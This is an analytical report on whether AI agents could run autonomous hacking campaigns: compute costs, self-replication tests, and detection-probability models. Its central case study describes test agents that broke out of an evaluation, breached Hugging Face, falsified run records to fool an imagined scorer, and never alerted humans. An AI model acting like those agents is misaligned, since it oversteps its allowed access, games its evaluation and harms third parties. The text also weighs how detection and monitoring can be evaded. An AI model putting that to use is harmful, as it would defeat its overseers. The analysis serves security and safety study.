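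In *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, Ee, Rosen and colleagues ask what an AI system would need to run hacking campaigns for weeks or months without human supervision. Such a system would have to match roughly what ten experienced hackers could do in several months with up to $1 million. They guess that these systems could become feasible between 2028 and 2030, extrapolating from tests in which AI abilities doubled every seven or eight months. The date would be earlier under the doubling time of about 4.2 months that AISI calculated this May.

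### Size, chips and money

Ee and colleagues estimate that the weights of a leading open model (one that anybody can download) take up 150 to 800 gigabytes. Ordinary malware takes up a few megabytes at most.

| File | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B, a large open model | 812 GB |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a mid-sized one | 65 GB |
| Mistral-7B, a small one, compressed | 3.8 GB |
| Volt Typhoon's malware | 6.25 MB |
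| WannaCry | 3.6 MB |
| Stuxnet | 0.5 MB |

Even the small compressed model is about a thousand times the size of WannaCry, the ransomware that spread worldwide in 2017. A running model also keeps powerful chips busy, which monitoring software can detect. Ee and colleagues therefore expect the model to stay on other machines and direct a small program inside the victim's network. Defenders can also look for the communication between the two.

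For hardware, the report suggests tens to hundreds of H100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) puts the rent of two H100s at $5 to $8 an hour, so a hundred would cost between $2.2 million and $3.5 million a year. An AI that covered this through ransomware would need 16 to 25 payments of the median size Verizon reports. Since 69% of victims don't pay, it would have to extort about 50 to 80 companies a year, and each one would add to the risk of getting caught. A few large payments would reduce the number of victims needed.

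An AI would also have trouble opening a bank account, because US banks have to verify the identity of a person or company first, and the law doesn't treat an AI as either. Cloud companies check their customers too, and a long contract for many chips usually requires a vetted business that passes a credit check. Ee and colleagues think a capable enough system might get past these obstacles. People can also give an AI money, as the US investor Marc Andreessen did when he gave $50,000 to Truth Terminal, a language model with an online following. But that project was a kind of performance art, and people might be less generous to an escaped AI.

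*RepliBench*, AISI's set of 86 tasks testing these skills, showed in 2025 that five leading models could start machines at cloud companies but struggled to pass identity checks or set up copies that would keep running. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers 11 of the benchmark's 20 groups of tasks, on which the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time and two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. By then, models did best at obtaining computing power and money, and worse at installing themselves on new machines and staying there. However, AISI had simplified the tasks, and it judged that the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

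The bill is also shrinking. Ee and colleagues cite research in which the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of two to three each year. If that continues, the hundred-chip bill would drop to between $80,000 and $440,000 in three years. That money would buy only today's level of ability, though, and defenders will have better models by then.

### What the self-replication tests copied

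Air and colleagues, at the non-profit Palisade Research, told AI agents to break into a server, install a model and the software it needs to act, and start it running. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 2 of 36 attempts. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 29 of 36. OpenAI's models improved over a similar period from 0 of 47 to 12 of 36, the latter with GPT-5.4. These counts exclude refusals. GPT-5.4 refused 46 times out of 82, so it succeeded in about 15% of all attempts.

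The researchers had the Claude and GPT models install an open model called Qwen, whose weights came to about 119 GB, because the Claude and GPT weights stay with their developers. A misaligned AI that did the same would take on the trouble and risk of a break-in to set up a different model, which might not share its goals.

The open models copied themselves. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16 of 48 attempts, on a single chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour. In a separate trial, it started on a machine in Canada and spread to others in the US, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction.

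Each target had one flaw of a well-known kind, no additional defences and the right chips, and the researchers told the agents which machine to attack. Palisade built a simulator that extrapolates from the results, and in it Opus produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours. But the simulator assumes an unlimited supply of targets, as The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* explains, and the researchers call the figure an upper limit. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck in practice would probably be finding reachable, vulnerable servers with suitable chips. A new class of attack would ease that bottleneck only if it let the AI break into servers that it couldn't get into through known flaws.

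In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, offensive security expert Jamieson O'Reilly doubts that such copying would go unnoticed, because sending 100 GB through a company's network for every new machine makes so much noise. His objection is strong for an ordinary office but weaker for places that work with AI, which have the hardware and where large transfers and busy chips are routine. The noise also protects a company only once someone looks at it. Air and colleagues report that each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, while companies in the Mandiant figures they cite typically took ten days to detect an intrusion.

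In October 2026, Anthropic published experiments on much less powerful machines. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* reports that 15 cheap Android TV boxes together ran a relatively large model, though slowly. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, models with under 30 billion parameters could do the separate steps of replication but struggled to complete the whole sequence. GLM-5.2 was the only open model in the study to complete it, and it did so in a simplified test. Anthropic expects small models to be able to replicate by the end of the year if they keep improving at their past rate.

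Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in this, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). He is right that a model running on television boxes is not a crisis. The experiment weakens the assumption that an escaped AI needs a data centre to survive, but surviving takes much less computing power than searching for new flaws. An AI spread thinly over household devices might be hard to switch off, which would favour long projects, but it would still have trouble doing the thousands of runs that such a search can take.

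Using many devices could make up for some of the slowness. Cybernews mentions a botnet, a network of hijacked machines, that included more than 1.8 million Android devices in 2025. That would be enough for 120,000 groups of 15 if every device were suitable, which is unlikely. The groups would also all share the model's blind spots.

### Thinking on the developer's computers

An AI that stays on its developer's machines doesn't have to rent computing power or pass an identity check. A thousand extra runs, which cost Anthropic nearly $20,000 in the OpenBSD search, would cost the AI almost nothing. But the developer can record every instruction the AI receives and everything it writes, so extra runs make it more likely to be detected.

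How much additional runs raise the chance of detection depends on how well anyone reads the records. Suppose, with invented figures, that each run has a 0.5% chance of alerting a reviewer. The chance that a thousand runs all go unnoticed is then below 1%. If the chance per run is only 0.01%, a thousand runs all go unnoticed about 90% of the time.

Recording what an AI does is easier than understanding it. AISI tested two ways of catching models that deliberately underperform, one based on what the model wrote and the other on its internal activity. Both became less accurate when a larger model did a complex task with tools, because honest mistakes looked too much like deliberate ones. Reviewers would face a similar problem in telling an odd line of research from a hostile one, although hiding an attack isn't the same as faking incompetence.

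Scientists linked with the Chinese technology company Alibaba reported in December 2025 that an experimental agent had escaped its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. Its makers evidently noticed what it had done, but an unnoticed case wouldn't have appeared in a study.

Close monitoring favours attacks that need few runs, such as using a known flaw or a password the AI already has. Research into a new attack class needs many runs, so it should be among the hardest things to hide. The exception is an AI whose job is security research, because looking for a new class would pass for ordinary work in a project like Anthropic's search with Mythos Preview. To detect concealment there, the developer would have to notice what the AI left out of its reports.

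### Steps that need people and things

In the earlier formula T = S + W/k, physical steps mostly belong to S, the part that extra copies can't shorten. If a project needs 900 days of thinking that copies can share, and a device that takes 60 days to arrive, a thousand copies finish in about 61 days. A million copies finish less than a day sooner.

Hardware matters most for attacks like Rowhammer, which depend on the exact chip. An AI could rent time on a common processor, but somebody has to buy, receive and connect an unusual industrial controller. Some hardware research also needs laboratory instruments and a person to use them. In AISI's internal studies, beginners succeeded at hard biology laboratory tasks with advice from a language model, but people still did the physical work.

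An AI that owned its chips would not have to rent them from companies that can switch it off. Ee and colleagues estimate that even one independent cluster might cost hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars. People would have to choose the site, install the equipment and maintain it. They might grow suspicious of a customer they never meet, report it to the police or steal the chips. As an illustration, if each person independently had a 5% chance of giving the project away, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one of ten people did.

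North Korea's fake remote workers illustrate this need. Ee and colleagues cite reports that North Korean operatives got jobs at more than 320 firms, using AI both to get hired and to do most of the work. They still needed people in the US to house the laptops from which they appeared to be working, and better AI would not have changed that, even if it had done more of the office work. US authorities took down one major operation of this kind in 2025.

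An AI loses much of its advantage when its attack enters an isolated network, one with no connection to the outside. Something or someone has to carry the attack in. Stuxnet, which attacked Iranian nuclear facilities, worked inside such networks because its makers had fixed its targets and sequence of actions in advance. Stuxnet was half a megabyte, while a large model is far too big to carry in that way, and Ee and colleagues note that many industrial sites lack computers that could run even a small one. The AI would have to plan the attack beforehand and then wait, possibly without hearing anything back. Its speed and parallel copies would help with the planning, but they wouldn't help it correct a mistake once the attack was inside.

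*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) argues that physical limits constrain software much less than they constrain robots. The paper compares a runaway armed robot to an industrial accident because the robot soon runs out of fuel and ammunition. Software can copy itself and attack again without fuel or ammunition.

An AI attacker needs chips and electricity, and both belong to somebody. It can gain the use of them over a network, which a robot can't do with fuel, so supply limits the AI less than it limits the robot. Dubber and Lazar have a fair point about attacks whose whole effect happens on connected computers, but they go too far in suggesting that supply problems don't apply in cyberspace.

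### Rehearsals and live attempts

An attacker with its own copy of the target's software can search it offline, where the target can't see. Each failure then uses only computing power, at the prices given in the earlier section on search. On the live system, a failure can also raise an alarm.

Suppose each live attempt succeeds with chance p, each failure has a chance d of detection, and detection ends the campaign. An attempt succeeds with chance p and ends in detection with chance (1 − p)d. Otherwise it fails unnoticed and the attacker is back where it started. Unnoticed failures only prolong the campaign, so the chance of success before detection is

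p / (p + (1 − p)d)

With p at 0.1% and d at 1%, the chance of success is about 9%, however many attempts the attacker can make. The campaign lasts 91 attempts on average. Offline, about 3,000 attempts with the same p would give a 95% chance of success.

| Chance of success per attempt (p) | d = 0.1% | d = 1% | d = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| 1% | 91% | 50% | 9% |
| 10% | 99% | 92% | 53% |
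| 50% | 99.9% | 99% | 91% |

In their report on detecting AI attackers, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) cite research suggesting that even modest improvements in detection could sharply reduce an attacker's chances. The formula gives a similar result for attackers that need many tries. Doubling d from 1% to 2% cuts the 9% chance of success to under 5%. For an attacker with a 50% chance per attempt, the same change only lowers the overall chance from 99% to 98%. Better detection therefore pushes attackers towards methods that already work reliably.

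The model leaves out the effects of an alarm and the attacker's other targets. After an alarm, the attacker may lose only one account, or defenders may watch more closely, which raises d. An attacker with a 9% chance against each of 20 similar companies has an 85% chance of getting into at least one, provided that an alarm at one doesn't warn the rest. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose an international exchange for pooling such warnings, which would make the 20 companies more like a single target. An AI that needs one particular system still has only a 9% chance.

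The attacker's best response is to do as much as possible offline, so that p is already high at the first live attempt. How much it can do offline depends on the target. Anyone can copy an open-source program such as OpenBSD, and anyone can buy many commercial products. A company's internal software, settings and alarms are much harder to reproduce without getting in first. If a service runs only on its owner's machines, the attacker may have nothing to practise on.

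Rehearsal also has to make an attack reliable, and current models can do much less when they have to be reliable. Ee and colleagues point out that an attacker may get only one chance to use an exploit against a well-defended system. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 could succeed half the time on tasks that take humans about 6.5 hours, but 80% of the time only on tasks that take them up to 55 minutes. Newer models do better at both success rates, but the gap means that a 50% score shouldn't be taken to show that a model is ready for a single attempt.

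### Whether new methods are quieter

A familiar method usually has a track record, so an attacker has some idea of p, the chance of success per attempt, before trying it. Defenders also know the method and have alarms for it. A new class of attack may not match any alarm. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect AI attackers to get past many existing alarms through new and varied behaviour, though they also say that almost nothing is known about how such attackers behave. If a new method lowered d, the chance of detection per attempt, to 0.01%, even a 0.1% chance of success per attempt would give the attacker a 91% chance of getting in before being detected.

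Whether d is that low depends on how the method fails. A failed attempt to exploit a memory error often crashes the program. Offline, that crash helps the searcher, but on the live system it may lead an engineer to investigate. Attacks like Spectre are hard to discover, but a failed attempt crashes nothing and so attracts little attention. If an attacker can find them at all, the new classes of attack that are hardest to discover may therefore be the safest to test on a real target.

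But a new exploit hides only the attacker's entry. The attacker still has to open files, use accounts and move data, and existing alarms cover those actions. Copying hundreds of gigabytes of model weights out of a company is equally conspicuous whether the attacker got in with a new exploit or a stolen password.

An attacker also has more to lose by using a new method. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend decoy systems that attract AI attackers so that defenders can study what they do. Trying a new class of flaw on a decoy may give away years of research in one attempt, while trying a known flaw reveals little that defenders didn't know.

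### Copies that get in each other's way

A thousand copies can search a thousand files offline at once. Against a single live system, where each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success (p) and a 1% chance of detection (d), they still have only about a 9% chance of succeeding between them if defenders react to the first alarm. Working in parallel only ends the campaign sooner. If all thousand attempts finished before anyone could react, the chance of at least one success would rise to 63%, but detection would be almost certain. That might suit an attacker that wants to cause immediate damage, but it is a poor plan for one that needs to stay in the system.

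Copies can also spoil each other's work. One copy may enter a network undetected, and another may then crash a machine there and alert the defenders. Suppose each of 100 copies has a 1% chance of making such a mistake on a given day. The chance of at least one mistake that day is then 63%. Human organisations handle this by giving each unit its own territory. Ee and colleagues doubt that this would be enough for large numbers of independent AI agents and regard the problem as unsolved.

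An AI attacker also has to coordinate its copies. A central controller can keep them out of each other's way, but defenders who find it can stop the whole operation. Without a controller, the copies have to keep each other informed, and 100 copies make 4,950 pairs. Not every pair has to communicate, but each message takes time and may leave a trace.

The copies' similarity is another risk for the attacker. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect AI agents to vary their behaviour more than ordinary malware, which runs the same routine on every machine, so one fix can stop it everywhere. But copies that behave differently can still have identical weights. Defenders who capture one set can study it on their own machines, where the remaining copies can't see them, and look for a weakness that all the copies share.

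## What AI agents did in the intrusions of 2026

The calculations about detection and coordination have so far used invented figures. Some real figures come from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. The agents worked in large numbers, had no use for money and left records of their reasoning, so the case is the closest thing yet to direct evidence of how a misaligned AI chooses its attacks.

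*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of what the agents were trying to do. The three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. Words such as "believed" and "wanted" refer here to what the agents wrote in their step-by-step reasoning.

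### A test with impossible tasks

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of 898 hacking tasks. Each task names a program and a flaw in it, and the agent has to use that flaw to obtain a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in worked. Under the instructions, getting the flag any other way counted as a failure. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. Each was supposed to work alone, and some had budgets large enough to run for days.

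The test's makers estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into through the flaw named in the task. In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI counts 198 tasks (22%) that no model has ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. Both models ran without the filters that block dangerous hacking requests in OpenAI's products. OpenAI says its ordinary product settings can reduce the tendency to attack outside systems in this test more than a hundredfold, though it calls some of these experiments preliminary.

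### How the agents organised themselves

Late on 8 July, an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 decided that its task was impossible. It had noticed that other agents used the same internal software service, so it left a request for help there, and others answered. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

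The next morning, a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of findings and let it take over. The successor decided to delegate, and over the following days it issued hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all those on the message board. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with the successor.

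A single run lasted hours or days, but the project could continue after any particular agent had stopped, which weakens one of the limits on an AI attacker's patience. On 19 July, agents running a different internal OpenAI model found access material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator control of the software service. Whether or not the earlier agents meant to leave it for a successor, replacing the model didn't undo their work.

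The agents also got in each other's way, much as theory would predict for a large group of copies. They made rules about who owned a shared file, who could order a halt and who could veto a plan. When the owner of one file stopped responding, a teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections and then took over. The owner later thanked it. Another agent proposed a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. One agent ordered the others to leave its work alone, then found that somebody had overwritten it. After an agent accidentally impersonated another on 13 July, some of them began signing their messages cryptographically.

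Some agents gave up their runs to help the group. Certain experiments could crash an agent or ruin its chance of completing its task, so recruiters looked for volunteers among agents that had little budget left or thought they had already disqualified themselves. One recruiter told a reluctant agent that the result would save hundreds of others, and the agent seems to have agreed. Another agent volunteered for a test that might shut it down permanently, and its record ends right after the test.

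These sacrifices were often smaller than they sound. An agent that expects to fail its task loses almost nothing by ending early, so its L in the formula for a campaign's value is close to zero. A few agents did help at the risk of failing tasks they might still have passed. Either way, expendable copies can carry out experiments that no human gang would ask of its members, which makes new methods easier to research.

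### Why they attacked Hugging Face

Within hours of starting the message board, the agents had solved their original problem by finding a way to work out the correct flag for any task. But they concluded from the paper describing ExploitGym that the scorer would read the record of each run and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw.

OpenAI ran no such check. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have scored perfectly by handing in the flags they already had. Instead, they started several large projects to deceive a scorer they had imagined, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of one of those projects. Having 1,200 agents didn't correct the mistake. Nearly all were copies of one model, had read the same paper, and were reading each other's messages.

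Agents had been looking for a way into Hugging Face because they thought it might hold records of other models taking the test. About 700 of them eventually took part. The investigators used AI to sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Most of these agents gave several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
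| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Infrastructure or credentials to share | 66 |
| Seeing what they could find | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The AI judged that for about 60 of the 100, the main motive was to learn about the scorer, and for about 30, to find solutions or records. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check these classifications in detail, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

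In its technical timeline, quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face instead treats the whole intrusion as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. OpenAI also describes the agents as looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues are probably closer to the truth, because they had access to the agents' reasoning, while Hugging Face inferred the motive from the agents' actions. Agents that were confident their tasks had no solutions would also have had little use for stolen ones.

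On either account, the agents were trying to get a better score. The only customer content they accessed at Hugging Face was five datasets that appear to relate to ExploitGym or a similar test. By then they could run their own commands on 41 production servers and had full control of at least one machine. A criminal with the same access would have had plenty to sell or hold for ransom.

The vague reasons in the table also make economic sense. Many of the agents had no clear idea how Hugging Face would help them, and the first one to run commands there wrote that the logs might contain something useful and that it had a large budget. A criminal can't spend days on such an uncertain payoff, but an agent has reason to try even when the chance of success is small, if it can't use its budget for anything else and faces no penalty for failure that it cares about.

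Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One noted this but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered telling a human, but found none that told one.

Yet one agent refused to use social engineering, a method criminals use all the time. Another agent in its group had found access to an email account and suggested writing to a researcher to ask for a private dataset. The first agent vetoed this as social engineering, and the other complied. Agents in the same campaign did not avoid deception consistently, since some described malicious uploads as harmless tests. This is a single case, but it suggests that an AI's training can steer it away from a familiar method that takes little effort or money.

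### How they got in

The first public accounts of the break-in differed. The Record noted that OpenAI cited stolen credentials and an undisclosed flaw, while Hugging Face described a malicious dataset that abused its data-processing system. According to OpenAI's August report, the agents used credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed on the internet, then uploaded datasets that exploited flaws in Hugging Face's own software.

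OpenAI doesn't sort the entries by novelty, but its descriptions are detailed enough to do so.

| System the agents entered | Date | Level of novelty |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal package service, as administrator | 26 June | New flaw of a known class |
| The internet, from inside the test | 8–9 July | New flaw of a known class |
| A user's account at an unnamed storage service | By 9 July | Exposed credentials |
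| A test application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud company | 9 July | Misconfiguration |
| Hugging Face user accounts | 10 July | Exposed credentials |
| Hugging Face's production servers | 11 July | New flaws of known classes |
| OpenAI's package service, by running code on it | 13 July | New flaw of a known class |
| A machine in OpenAI's research systems | 19 July | Known flaw |

The agents did not need a new class of attack to get in. The flaws at Hugging Face came from trusting an uploaded file too much. One let the file fetch data it should not have had, and the other ran part of the file as code, the same basic mistake as the SQL injection in MOVEit. The known flaw of 19 July was a recently published Linux flaw, and the agents found an existing exploit for it and adapted it.

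New flaws of known kinds seem to have been plentiful. The package service was JFrog's Artifactory, and Willison (2026) counted eight flaws credited to OpenAI in the notes for one release. The agents may not have used all eight. Fortune (2026) reports that JFrog has fixed the flaw that let the agents out of the test.

The agents also worked quickly. One found working Hugging Face credentials at about 09:40 on 10 July. By 04:40 the next morning the same agent could read files on a company server, and at about 16:00 another agent ran its own commands on one. Less than 13 hours later, the agents had administrative access to several groups of machines.

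The projects to deceive the scorer went much worse. They started earlier and took up most of the agents' activity on the board between the evening of 9 July and the attack on Hugging Face, but by 13 July the agents still had no general way to fool the scorer. Many runs had ended by then, which cut the work short. The search was also harder because the agents couldn't check their attempts. A server either returns a secret file or doesn't, so an agent knows at once whether an attempt has worked. The imagined scorer would judge a run only after it had ended, and since the scorer didn't exist, no experiment could have confirmed that the agents had fooled it.

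OpenAI concludes that groups of agents like these "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions", though they make attackers considerably more capable. Hugging Face's timeline likewise describes a "standard escalation shape" once the agents were inside. Hugging Face has an interest in presenting its attacker as formidable, while OpenAI might prefer the incident to look manageable, so their agreement is some evidence that the methods were conventional.

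The attack's organisation was less conventional. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) emphasises that such agents lower the cost of a broad, patient campaign with many stages. The agents applied cheap labour to ordinary weaknesses and found enough of them that they didn't need to look for other kinds.

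Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in the weeks after the attack, two other laboratories, Anthropic and Meta, said their models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

### Alarms that nobody connected

The agents were conspicuous. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, or roughly 160 an hour. OpenAI's monitoring had raised an alarm on 27 June, two weeks before the agents got into Hugging Face's servers. Staff traced the activity behind the alarm to an ExploitGym test and decided they didn't need to stop it.

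A week later, the agents' traffic took the package service down. OpenAI then discovered that agents had gained administrator control, closed the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its own systems and cut the agents off on 13 July. An alert on 19 July finally led OpenAI to contain the agents, but OpenAI did not connect them with Hugging Face until the next day.

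The earlier detection formula assumed that an alarm ends the campaign. Alarms were frequent in this case, but to end the campaign, somebody also had to recognise that they came from an attack.

The agents' biggest setback may have been an accident. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of them stopped at once, including all eleven that the investigators' AI had identified as the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues don't know why. Activity fell sharply afterwards, which might mean that such a group depends on its coordinators, but the effect of losing them can't be isolated because so many other agents stopped too.

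### What the investigators could not check

OpenAI set the dates for the outside investigation, which concentrated on 7 to 13 July, and agreed its seven questions with the investigators. Wijk and colleagues did not examine the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in at OpenAI itself, or whether agents had used the same message board to attack other companies. OpenAI could remove confidential material from their report, but they say that nothing important to their conclusions is missing except where they note it. The investigators took no payment. They admit that they considered whether a harsh report would discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of their drafting decisions, but they stand by their findings.

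The larger problem was the volume of material. The investigators had about 1,300 records of individual runs, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied on AI agents to read them. The agents made mistakes, such as missing a large amount of data for an early chart. They were also copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. Wijk and colleagues didn't notice the agents lying but aren't confident that they would have caught it.

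Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the records, apparently as small tests of ways to deceive the scorer. The investigators found no extensive falsification, but successful falsification would be hard to detect.

The analysis used roughly $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free. That is at least 20 times what Anthropic spent on its thousand-run search of OpenBSD. Extensive traces of an attack help defenders only if they can afford to analyze them. These were expensive to analyze even though they included the attackers' private reasoning, which a company that suffers an ordinary intrusion doesn't see.

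### How far the evidence reaches

The 700 attackers were closer to a sample of one, because they were mostly copies of a single model, took the same test and shared their ideas on the same board. Once one agent had shown that it could read files at Hugging Face, more than 90% of those already active on the board joined in. Their agreement doesn't show that 700 independent attackers would have made the same choice.

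OpenAI had also given these agents hacking tasks and switched off many of its safeguards, which helps explain why they used hacking methods. But similar behaviour had appeared in ordinary work. On 8 May, an agent that couldn't complete a spreadsheet task offline tried to break through to the internet. A few days later, agents that needed a missing protein database began leaving each other notes, and one of them used an exposed Hugging Face credential to search for the file. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded this sort of probing. Being blocked from finishing a task seems to have mattered at least as much as what the task was about.

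The agents were indifferent to profit, but they did have a short-term goal, since their score depended on a run that would end within days. An AI that wanted to survive for years would have more reason to develop secret methods and avoid drawing attention. The case is therefore good evidence of how an attacker with cheap labour and no profit motive behaves, but poor evidence of how one with long-term plans would.

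These agents made little effort to hide from people. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents often reasoned about getting past automated checks, but rarely, and only weakly, about deceiving humans. Like the counts of zero-days, published cases probably underrepresent quiet attacks and new methods.

Discovered attacks could greatly underrepresent new attack classes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in ten attacks by AI agents used a new class, and that defenders discovered half of the ordinary attacks but only 5% of the new kind. New classes would then make up about 1% of discovered attacks, and there would be about an 80% chance that a set of twenty discovered attacks included none.

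The July agents also always found a familiar way into the systems they targeted: an exposed password, a published flaw or a new flaw of an old kind. We therefore can't infer from their behaviour what they would have tried against a system with none of these weaknesses.

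## When a new kind of attack beats a known one

An attacker has to find a new kind of attack or give up only if a system has no exposed passwords, no published flaws and no undiscovered flaws of a familiar kind. Hardly any system is in that condition, so familiar methods usually have some chance of working and a capable AI would have a choice. It might take the easiest way in, as human attackers do, or find attacks no human would have thought of. If searching takes little enough compute, it might also prepare both and decide later which to use.

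Few writers on misaligned AI have directly addressed the choice between a new kind of attack and a known one. Scenarios in that field tend to include a hack but leave out the method, so most of the arguments come from computer security.

### The easiest way in

Charles Pfleeger's textbook *Security in Computing* calls the basic idea the principle of easiest penetration. Defenders should expect an intruder to use any available way in, not necessarily the most obvious or the best defended. The principle applies whether or not the attacker cares about money or a career, as long as the attacker wants what is inside and gets no extra reward for ingenuity. This is true of most misaligned AIs as well as burglars.

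Rainer Böhme and Tyler Moore modeled this idea in *The Iterated Weakest Link* (2009). A system has several ways in, each with a different cost to the attacker, who always takes the cheapest. The defender has only a rough idea of which one that is. An attack reveals this weakest link, and the defender blocks it. The attacker then moves on to the next cheapest, and this continues until every remaining way in costs more than a successful attack is worth.

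Suppose, with invented figures, that success is worth $50,000 to an attacker who has five ways to break in. Four are known methods that cost $1,000, $5,000, $20,000 and $100,000, and the fifth is a new class of attack that costs $2 million. The attacker gives up once the defender has blocked the first three. If AI cuts every cost to a tenth, the fourth known method becomes worthwhile at $10,000, but the new class still costs $200,000, so the attacker never uses it.

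Böhme and Moore also show that a defender who is unsure where the weak points are can sensibly spend little at first and use attacks to learn where to spend more. That is reasonable when the defender loses only a small part of the system's value in each attack, but it would be reckless if the first successful attack could let an AI copy itself out of its developer's control.

The model doesn't account for new classes of attack because it starts from the defender's list of possible ways in, which by definition doesn't include them. Its estimates of how hard each attack is also come from experience with human attackers, and an AI might find some things easy that people find hard.

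### Attacks that people would not think of

Schneier (2021) argued in *Hackers Used to Be Humans. Soon, AIs Will Hack Humanity* that AI systems consider more types of solution than people do and follow complex paths that people haven't considered. In a football simulation, an AI learned to kick the ball out of play because the goalkeeper then had to throw it in and leave the goal open. In another simulation, an AI meant to run to a finish line made itself very tall and fell across it. A robot vacuum meant to avoid bumping into things learned to drive backwards because it had no sensors at the back.

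These solutions were strange but easy. Falling over, for example, takes less learning than running. The AIs found them while looking for anything that worked, not for novelty. So Schneier's argument doesn't have to conflict with the principle of easiest penetration. If what is easy for an AI differs enough from what is easy for us, its easiest way into a system could be one that no human has ever listed.

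Schneier says that to make this kind of discovery, an AI needs someone to give it a goal and the system's rules in a form it can understand, and it needs feedback on how well it is doing. He thought the ambiguity of most human institutions would protect them in the near term. Software has much less of that protection, because a program already consists of formal rules and "read this secret file" is a clear goal. But an AI searching for a new class of attack still lacks the steady feedback that a simulated runner gets.

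In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, October 2025), Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron argue that an AI needs to excel in only one of four respects to be useful to an attacker: speed, scale, scope or sophistication. They expect it to excel in all four eventually. Only sophistication points clearly towards new kinds of attack, since the other three also make old attacks faster and more common. The essay's evidence is mostly about quantity. Seven teams in a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, found 54 new flaws in four hours of computing, and the company XBOW submitted more than 1,000 in a few months.

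One reader, Clive Robinson, replied that "sophistication" here meant only doing known things faster and on a larger scale, because language models can't reason. That claim about reasoning is hard to maintain now that models link several flaws into complete attacks. His description of the attacks has held up better, since those that AI systems have carried out so far consist very largely of known techniques.

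### Keeping a new method in reserve

The same essay suggests that attackers could search for flaws during an operation instead of months in advance. Human teams have usually had to choose their exploits before they start, because writing one took weeks. An AI could start with a stolen password, see what software the network runs, and search that software for flaws only when it gets stuck. It wouldn't spend effort on exploits it didn't need, and a newly found flaw would have had little time to leak or be fixed.

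This works well for new flaws of familiar kinds, which a model can sometimes find and exploit within hours. A new attack class might take years to develop, so the attacker would have to do that beforehand and keep it for a target that resists everything else. Building such a reserve is more practical when search takes few resources. Defenders could then no longer be sure that an attacker would give up once they had closed every familiar way in.

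But a method held in reserve is useless until the attacker has a reason to risk using it, and that reason depends on more than the resources needed to develop the method.

### The same choice at different stakes

We can use the formula for a campaign's value, V = P·B − F − n·c − D·L, to compare a known method with a new class of attack. The figures here are invented, and the cost of individual attempts (n·c) is set to zero. The known method costs $10,000 to develop (F) and has a 10% chance of success (P). The new class costs $2 million to develop and has a 30% chance. We first assume that detection would neither harm the attacker nor make the method less useful, so D·L is also zero.

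| Situation | Known method | New class |
|---|---|---|
| Success is worth $5 million | $0.49 million | −$0.5 million |
| Success is worth $20 million | $1.99 million | $4 million |
| $5 million, with development a hundred times cheaper | $0.50 million | $1.48 million |
| $5 million, but the known method has a 40% chance | $1.99 million | −$0.5 million |
| $1 billion, with $500 million to lose from detection | $50 million | −$2 million |

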